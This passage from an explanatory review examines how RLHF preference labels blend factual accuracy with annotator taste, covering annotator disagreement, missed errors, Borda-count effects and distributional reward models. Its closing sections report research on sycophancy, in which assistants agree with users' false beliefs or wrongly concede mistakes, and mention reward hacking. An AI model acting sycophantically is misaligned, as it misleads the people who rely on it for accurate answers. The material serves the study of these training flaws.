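P(A chosen) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

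Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Without ℓ, a feature that merely accompanies length would look important, because annotators often favour longer answers. To make β easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into a change in win rate, the chance that an answer with the feature beats one without it.

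In the paracetamol example, the sympathy and advice in answer B would shift its embedding a good deal, while changing "4" to "6" would hardly move it. The method could therefore detect a preference for warm answers but miss the difference in dose. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness, which is one reason they removed objective queries.

The table gives some of the larger effects. Besides LMArena, HH-RLHF and PRISM, it covers Community Alignment, in which annotators compare four answers written to reflect diverse values; Reddit comments ranked by upvotes; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; and the preference data mixture used to train Tulu 3, an open model.

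| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs with this difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Frames its content cautiously, without commitment | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
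| PRISM | Gives an informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
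| Tulu 3 mixture | Uses coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |

Most of these features concern an answer's manner or its willingness to help. One LMArena feature involves a checkable fact, because it covers answers that claim to be able to generate images when the other answer says it can't. If the claim is false, it is an error about what the model can do, yet making it lowers an answer's win rate by only 3 points, while using Markdown raises the win rate by six times as much.

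Tastes also depend on the audience. When Movva and colleagues used a language model to look for the same features across datasets, they found that flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Informality did well on LMArena and very badly in PRISM. Facts, such as whether a dose of a drug is safe, don't change between datasets, so a preference that reverses from one group of annotators to another probably has little to do with facts.

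Individual annotators also differ. In Community Alignment, many people rated enough conversations for the researchers to estimate how much each feature's effect varied from person to person. The preference between prose and lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most variable feature. Annotators preferred lists overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

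A feature's description can suggest the wrong motive. The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment seems closer to a judgment of relevance than to a view about the environment. In the examples, a user asks what to wear to a formal event, and one answer strays from the question by urging them to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake. Hostility to environmentalism is also a less likely explanation because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The regression can't separate these two motives.

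LMArena's penalty for refusals holds up better on inspection. The pairs where this feature is strongest mostly contrast a proper refusal of a sexual or otherwise harmful request with an answer that complied, and voters overwhelmingly picked the answer that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. The reversal replaced the voters' values with ones that most developers would prefer, and corrected no factual errors. Coyne's extension model treats annotators who disagree with the designers in the same way.

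To measure how much of the choice such features explain, Movva and colleagues compared the features' predictions with those of an ordinary reward model, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so about four active features per pair captured roughly two-thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The researchers suggest that the gap may partly reflect correctness that depends on the prompt, which the features can't capture. The filter had already removed the mathematics and coding questions on which correctness counts most, so the 93% doesn't prove that LMArena voters care only about style.

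Annotators' own explanations are better evidence of how often they chose an answer because it was correct. Some annotators for the Community Alignment dataset explained in writing why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues used 5,000 of these notes to check their method, and found that 60% mentioned at least one of the features active in the pair of answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the notes give factual reasons, although sorting a few hundred would be enough for a first estimate.

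Even that estimate would need care, because people are poor at explaining their own choices. One annotator gave a factual reason for praising an answer but got the fact wrong. The annotator said the answer made clear that Sketch, a design program, is only for iOS, when the answer had said macOS.

### Why annotators disagree

Another approach is to look at pairs on which annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They obtained the individual labels, which the published versions had merged.

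MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. They marked which answer was better, or a tie, and whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators, who scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between an annotator's two scores as their preference. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, and left out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

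By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Agreement measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's original release had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so the released data showed less disagreement than there had been among the annotators.

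To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
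| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts and garbled output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. Three of the researchers tested the scheme by independently labelling 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is respectable for such a task, but it leaves real doubt about individual pairs. The samples are also too small for a difference of a few points between rows to be meaningful.

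The last row covers only disagreements, so it doesn't give the factual share of preference data. The analysis leaves out every pair on which annotators agreed. Suppose four people compare the answers about paracetamol and all notice that 6 grams is dangerous. They all choose the same answer, so the pair is left out and the error that decided their choice isn't counted. The errors in the table are mainly ones that somebody missed or didn't mind. Multiplying the shares suggests that disagreements involving errors make up about 5 or 6 of every 100 pairs in each dataset, but pairs that errors decided could be far more common.

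Some evidence suggests that preference judgments are largely factual. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on HelpSteer2 in which annotators' ratings of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their ratings of its overall quality. The annotators may well have judged quality largely by correctness. They may also have assumed that an answer they liked was correct, and the agreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

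The rows don't divide neatly into facts and values either. Zhang and colleagues point out that annotators may disagree over an error because it is hard to detect or because they differ on how much it matters. Checking a source could settle the first kind of dispute. The second resembles Anna and Carol's disagreement about burglaries, in which both accepted the same facts.

Other rows also include questions that can be checked. The example for disputes about capability is a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", which equals 20. One answer said it was impossible to evaluate, and the other tried to interpret it. When a prompt has two readings, the developer could often settle which one was meant by asking the user.

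Still, the study suggests that careless annotators are not the main cause of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements. Two careful people can, for example, want different amounts of detail about hot pot in Chongqing. Ordinary reward models capture such disagreement poorly. The researchers trained one on majority votes in MultiPref, and it gave the chosen answer an average probability of 79% when no annotator had opposed that answer and still 66% when most annotators had called a tie. Its preferences were about as strong on diverging pairs as on agreed ones.

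### Labels that express neither a fact nor a value

Some labels may not reflect any judgment about accuracy or taste. They may instead be non-attitudes, which are responses from people who hold no stable opinion on the question. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave only weakly related answers. They had apparently answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

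Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should look for non-attitudes in annotation before deciding how to combine labels. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. People assemble constructed preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Measurement artifacts come from a fault in the task or from misreading it. Genuine preferences are fairly stable and persist when the question is reworded.

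They propose four checks on a response, all of which look for consistency:

- **Time:** does the annotator rate the same item similarly on another occasion?
- **Framing:** does the rating survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- **Order:** does it survive a change in the order of presentation?
- **Related items:** does the annotator take a consistent position on other questions about the same value?

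Most preference datasets don't allow these checks, because the same person rarely judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms, which allow them at least in part. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. Both datasets record ratings on scales of about 100 points, so the results are only indirect evidence about choices between two answers, which may be easier to make consistently.

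The researchers compared pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 240 of 673 (36%) were. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. PRISM's pooled rate is much lower than its median, presumably because a few people with many similar pairs rated them consistently.

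In 44 of PRISM's inconsistent cases, the prompt and answer were identical each time, so wording could not explain the different ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

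The 57% is a share of cases that were already inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. Exact repeats are also an unusual sample. People seldom type the same long question twice, so greetings are probably much more common among the repeats than in the whole dataset.

More worryingly, harm ratings sometimes changed with a prompt's wording. PluriHarms found three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of the comparisons. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same thing while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

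Ghafouri and colleagues found that such inconsistency leaned in one direction, so it would not tend to cancel out across many annotators as random inconsistency would. The more consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. With as few ratings per prompt as is usual in RLHF, removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

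The effect is large, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. The scale itself could explain part of the pattern. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and will look both reliable and strict. Filtering for consistency would then favour strict annotators whether or not they had thought harder about the prompts. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

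Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because annotators who passed attention checks and did well on clear-cut items were also inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it when recruiting.

Consistency is also a weaker test for checkable judgments than for values. An annotator who firmly but wrongly believes that 6 grams of paracetamol is safe will give the same answer every time, under any wording, and pass all four checks. Consistency checks also can't detect different readings of the instructions. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will seem reliable even though they are answering different questions.

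Non-attitudes can occur with factual content as well as small talk. Ghafouri and colleagues mention routine factual responses alongside greetings as content that gives people little basis for a preference. In the invented set, 40 pairs had a correct answer but no difference in accuracy. Many of those could produce non-attitudes, for example when both answers name the right capital and the annotator has to pick one. Survey researchers have found that offering "I don't know" as an option dramatically changes the distribution of answers. An interface that doesn't allow ties, like the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, records a preference for every such pair.

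## How taste enters factual labels and the reward model

Even when a question has a correct answer, annotators can choose between responses based on taste. An annotator who overlooks a mistake has to choose on some other basis, often style. The reward model then learns from both these choices and informed ones.

### Which errors annotators notice

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with models that are now old. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, checked each text for ten kinds of error. Another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

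The researchers then used a Lasso regression, which drops predictors that add little, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. The regression dropped four kinds of error, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so there were too few examples to tell whether people mind them.

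The people rating quality may have noticed the factual errors and not minded them, or they may have missed them. A false claim is harder to spot than a refusal because catching it usually means looking it up. Even the crowdworkers who were checking for errors agreed less about factual mistakes (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

A second test showed that general impressions affect factual judgments. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal response with a distractor, which the same model had written for a different prompt. A distractor is irrelevant but should be no less accurate, and the researchers told crowdworkers to judge accuracy regardless of the request. The crowdworkers rated the distractor lower than the normal response over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in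 the distractors. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide whether a response is good and then judge its details accordingly.

The researchers next varied how confident the texts sounded. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it well. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out refusals:

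| Style of the text | Share with errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with errors, according to the researchers | First share divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious texts, which had the fewest, and the fewest in the assertive texts, which had the most. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own percentages are rough, since 300 texts across five styles leaves only about 60 for each, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

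Assertive texts also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether assertiveness raised the ratings or raters found texts more assertive because they were good.

### When more labels make the reward model worse

A small calculation shows how missed errors can reverse a factual label. Suppose one answer says that the daily limit for paracetamol is probably 4 grams but that the user should check the packet. The other states flatly that it is 6 grams. Each annotator notices the error with probability d and then picks the correct answer. Annotators who miss it choose by style, and only 20% of them pick the hedged answer. The chance that the correct answer wins a comparison is

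d + (1 − d) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8d

This is below 50% whenever d is below 0.375. The last column gives the log-odds of winning, which is the lead that a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from unlimited labels.

| Chance of noticing the error (d) | Correct answer wins | Correct answer's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 0.2 | 36% | −0.58 |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 68% | +0.75 |

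At d = 0.2, collecting more labels makes the majority less likely to be correct. A single annotator picks the correct answer 36% of the time, a majority of three 30%, and a majority of eleven only 17%. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, because each annotator is right less than half the time. A reward model trained on a few labels might rank the answers correctly by luck, but one trained on thousands will almost certainly rank the wrong answer higher.

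The ratios in the last column of Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that values of d around 0.2 or lower are plausible. The ratios aren't measured detection rates, because some of the errors crowdworkers reported may have been false alarms. The crowdworkers were looking for errors, and annotators who only have to choose an answer may check less carefully. The result also depends on the 20% figure for style, which is invented. If 40% of the annotators who missed the error picked the correct, hedged answer, it would win whenever d was above about 0.17.

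A developer can therefore fix the label either by making style matter less or by helping annotators catch more errors.

### What tools add

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They built a large preference dataset with the help of fewer than 20 trained annotators. The annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. To measure what this added, the researchers had annotators clean up training data for a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

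Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, as in ordinary annotation, raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators had notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed, and to 3.2 points under the full protocol with tools. Each group of annotations covered different pairs, and reward models trained on those pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the clean-up, so the 0.4-point gain may not be a real improvement.

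The researchers also relabelled their human-verified pairs by several methods and counted how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

"Retrieved examples" are similar pairs that people had already labelled and that a program added to the language model's prompt.

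Combining people and language models raised agreement by 6 points on objective pairs but by only 1 point on subjective ones, compared with people working without the tools. This would be expected if the tools mainly help people catch errors. Retrieved examples helped about equally with both, adding 6 and 7 points. They can show a language model what this team tends to like as well as how it judges facts.

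This comparison favours the methods with tools, because the annotators who produced the original labels had used tools too. A method can also match their labels and still be wrong. The researchers separated objective from subjective pairs by how controversial the labels were, which is only a rough guide. Language models classed about 75% of the dataset's pairs as objective, but 73% of its prompts were requests for information or coding tasks, so other datasets may have a much lower share of objective pairs.

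### Correctness and overall quality in HelpSteer2

The near-perfect agreement between correctness and quality that Zhang and colleagues cited comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). In that dataset, the correlation between annotators' ratings of an answer's correctness and its helpfulness is 0.943, compared with 0.853 in the original HelpSteer. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that newer models nearly always write coherently, so facts have become more important in deciding which answers are helpful.

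Part of the correlation between correctness and helpfulness comes from how the scales are defined. The correctness scale also covers completeness and whether the answer did what the user asked, so an accurate answer that leaves out half the task loses points on both scales. This makes the correlation weaker evidence that preference labels on such data are mostly factual judgments.

The same annotators also gave both ratings, so their general impression of an answer could have influenced both. Wang, Dong and colleagues report that agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was about 0.79 for both ratings after filtering. If the ratings are about that reliable and the errors in the two ratings are independent, averages over three annotators can correlate at no more than about 0.92. The actual correlation is slightly higher. This is weak evidence that annotators who overrate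 an answer's correctness also tend to overrate its helpfulness, since the calculation is rough and the margin is small.

Hosking and colleagues' results make it more plausible that a general impression affects ratings of correctness, since raters judged their distractors less accurate merely because they were irrelevant. They also found that errors correlated more strongly with quality ratings when the same people judged both than when separate groups did. A good test would have one group check HelpSteer2's answers against sources and another rate their helpfulness. If the correlation between correctness and helpfulness stayed close to 0.94, the facts would explain it better than a general impression would.

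Instructions can lead annotators to give facts more weight. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate the attributes of two answers before choosing between them. In the guidelines, they ranked correctness second only to following the prompt's instructions, above formatting and clarity, and told annotators to search the internet when unsure. Labels collected this way probably depend more on facts than do votes from visitors to a comparison site, who have no such instructions.

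### What a 60/40 split can mean

Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators choose answer A and 40 choose B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of log(60/40), or 0.41 points. Any of these situations could produce that split:

- A is correct but hedged, B is wrong but assertive, and half of the annotators notice the error (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6).
- B is correct but hedged, A is wrong but assertive, and only a quarter of the annotators notice the error (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 for B).
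- Both answers are correct, and 60 people like lists while 40 like prose.
- Nobody has a stable preference, and each annotator has a 60% chance of clicking on A, perhaps because of where it appears on the screen.

The training loss is identical in all four cases, but a developer would want to respond differently to each. The reward model should score A far above B in the first case and far below it in the second. In the third, the developer may want to keep both styles available, and in the fourth, the label is best ignored.

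Some splits over facts come from ambiguous questions. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if the question means the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it means the formation of Malaysia. They point out that a single ranking doesn't show whether the second-ranked answer is invalid or is valid on another reading of the question.

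Their experiment supports the idea less strongly. Twenty Malaysian participants judged whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three answers per prompt and three people judging each. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the same would have been true of about 80% of prompts.

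Developers often delete pairs on which annotators disagree. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators' raw choices was only 0.49 (weighted Cohen's kappa). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart, and then dropped those with an average preference close to zero, which were 22% of the samples. Agreement rose to 0.88. This filtering removes some noise, but it also removes pairs that split annotators because half of them got a fact wrong or because their tastes really differed. It leaves in pairs on which nearly everyone missed the same error.

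In early experiments, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that reward models trained on pairs labeled with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. They say this result is under-studied and report no figures for it.

### Pooled labels as an election

With more than two answers, pooling can produce a ranking that most annotators reject. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this in terms of hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, and whether they noticed an error.

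They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often, on average, it beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

When the model fits the labels as well as it can, it predicts the same number of wins for each answer as the data shows. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so the answers with the most wins must have the highest scores.

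Suppose there are three answers to the paracetamol question. A is correct but hedged. B is wrong, assertive and nicely formatted. C is wrong and assertive but badly formatted. Of 100 annotators, 60 notice the wrong dose and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 miss it, dislike hedging, and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, hedged) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
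| B (wrong, well formatted) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (wrong, badly formatted) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators noticed the error and preferred A to both wrong answers, B and C. But B has the highest average because everyone preferred it to C, and the fitted reward model scores it 0.31 points above A. Without C in the data, A would have scored 0.41 points above B.

In voting theory, A is a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over such a candidate. Citing Dai and Fleisig, the survey adds that the comparison with elections is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless variations and its answers change as developers collect more data. Real datasets also rarely compare every answer with every other. The theorem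 therefore shows that a wrong answer can come out on top, but not how often this will happen.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If 21 of the 60 people who noticed the error falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall below 60% and A would come first.

Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information reduces the benefit to each of 80 such users by 1 unit and increases the benefit to each of 20 low-income users by 20 units. The net benefit is 320 units, but the labels favor leaving the information out by 80 to 20. The researchers proved that no method using only comparisons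 can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit.

They also found that pooling does little harm if the variation from hidden context is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, because the reward model will then generally rank answers by their average benefit. Random slips of the mouse might meet this condition, but missed errors probably don't, because crowdworkers missed more of them in assertive texts than in cautious ones.

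### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

One response is to have the reward model predict a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance of preferring A is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the means, divided by the combined spread, into a probability. A wide spread suggests that something outside the text affects how people judge the answer.

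The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which annotators chose the more helpful answer for half of the pairs and the more harmless one for the other half. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers' means and attributed the rest to hidden context. Differences between means accounted for 89% of the variation for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. The figure fell to 53% for a model trained on both, so the method detected the mixture without any information about it.

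The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The figure was 13% for a distributional model that scored each answer near the bottom of the answer's predicted range. This model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

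A simpler method keeps a single score for each answer but uses estimates of disagreement during training. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, required a larger gap between the two answers' scores when people were likely to agree. They estimated agreement from ten votes simulated by a language model. They tested the result by asking three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. Only 44 pairs had prompts with one correct answer, so the difference between the two types of prompt is uncertain.

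Developers can also train a language model to predict directly how people's preferences split. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read two answers, A and B, and state the probability p that a person would prefer B. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label favoured B and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people prefer B, the model gets an average reward of 0.76 for stating 60% and 0.60 for stating 100%. It can therefore learn the split even if each pair in its training data has just one label.

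For one of the two models they trained, the mean squared error of the predicted shares was 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the best prompting method. But rescaling an untrained judge's confidence brought the error down to 0.084, so much of the gain didn't require training the judge. The votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen characters. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn a distribution of votes, but not whether those votes resemble real human disagreement.

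These methods can recover roughly how divided annotators are, but not why. A wide spread could come from missed errors, differences in taste or random clicking, because the methods treat all three as hidden context. A narrow spread isn't evidence of accuracy either, since annotators who all miss the same wrong dose will agree. In the example with d = 0.2, a perfectly calibrated judge would correctly predict that 64% of annotators prefer the answer with the 6-gram limit, even though that dose is dangerous.

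## What mixed labels do to trained models

A reward model that scores the 6-gram answer above the 4-gram one does harm only when developers use it to train a language model. Training then makes similar answers more common, including in conversations that no annotator saw. Researchers have blamed this process for models that agree with users' mistakes, argue persuasively for wrong answers and sound more confident than they should.

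Pooling facts and taste in one label is only one possible cause of these faults. Annotators may have been unable to spot errors, which would make even a label for accuracy alone unreliable. Developers may have optimised so hard that they caused reward hacking. Or the model may have learned the faults from ordinary text in pretraining. To isolate the effect of pooling, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same pairs from the same annotators, one with a combined label for accuracy and taste and the other with separate labels. Most well-known experiments change something else, so they are less direct evidence about pooling than they may seem.

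### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user wants to hear, even when it is inaccurate. If a user writes that the daily limit for paracetamol is 6 grams, a sycophantic model agrees, even though it would have answered "4 grams" if the user had only asked what the limit was.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user objected to its answer. To find out whether preference labels encouraged sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate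 how much each feature affected the annotator's choice.

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of an answer winning, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped, as one would expect if annotators weighed accuracy and agreement together. But the regression can't distinguish an annotator who knew the user was wrong and still liked the agreeable answer from one who shared the user's mistake.

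Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising a model against such labels. They used the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising N made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the model more often repeated users' mistakes about poets and slanted its feedback on arguments towards the user's opinion. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

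In another experiment, the reward model compared answers to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer won 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually strong because the researchers used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes are better evidence of a limited ability to judge the facts than of a preference for agreement.

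#### When training amplifies agreement

The same reward model can apparently either reduce or increase sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what determines which of these happens. They began with the optimal solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/τ).

Suppose the starting model agrees with the user about the 6 grams 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. The reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction, and τ is 1. After training, the model agrees with probability

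0.3 × e¹ / (0.3 × e¹ + 0.7) = 54%

Halving τ allows more drift and raises agreement to 76%. With τ back at 1, agreement falls to 14% if agreeing answers instead score one point lower than corrections. With the original scores, a starting model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 2.7%, because training would have few agreeing answers to amplify.

In practice, scores vary within each group, so whether training raises or lowers sycophancy depends on which group has the higher average of exp(r/τ). Under light optimisation, that is the group with the higher average reward, but under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh all the rest. Heavy optimisation can therefore increase sycophancy where lighter optimisation on the same labels would reduce it.

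Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model fits annotators' choices, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections exactly when their average log-odds of beating a correction are positive. They can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses 99% of the time to an unusually clear tenth correction. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so light training would make agreement slightly rarer.

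To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, which they scored with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

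This test holds the starting model and the selection method fixed, so it is good evidence that the reward determines the direction. It doesn't explain why some rewards favour agreement. Annotators might value supportive answers or share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions matter more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they didn't test this.

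They also derived the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the 54% example, the penalty would be exactly one point. To apply it, a developer has to know which of the user's beliefs are false, so someone has to settle the factual question separately.

#### What was there before preference training

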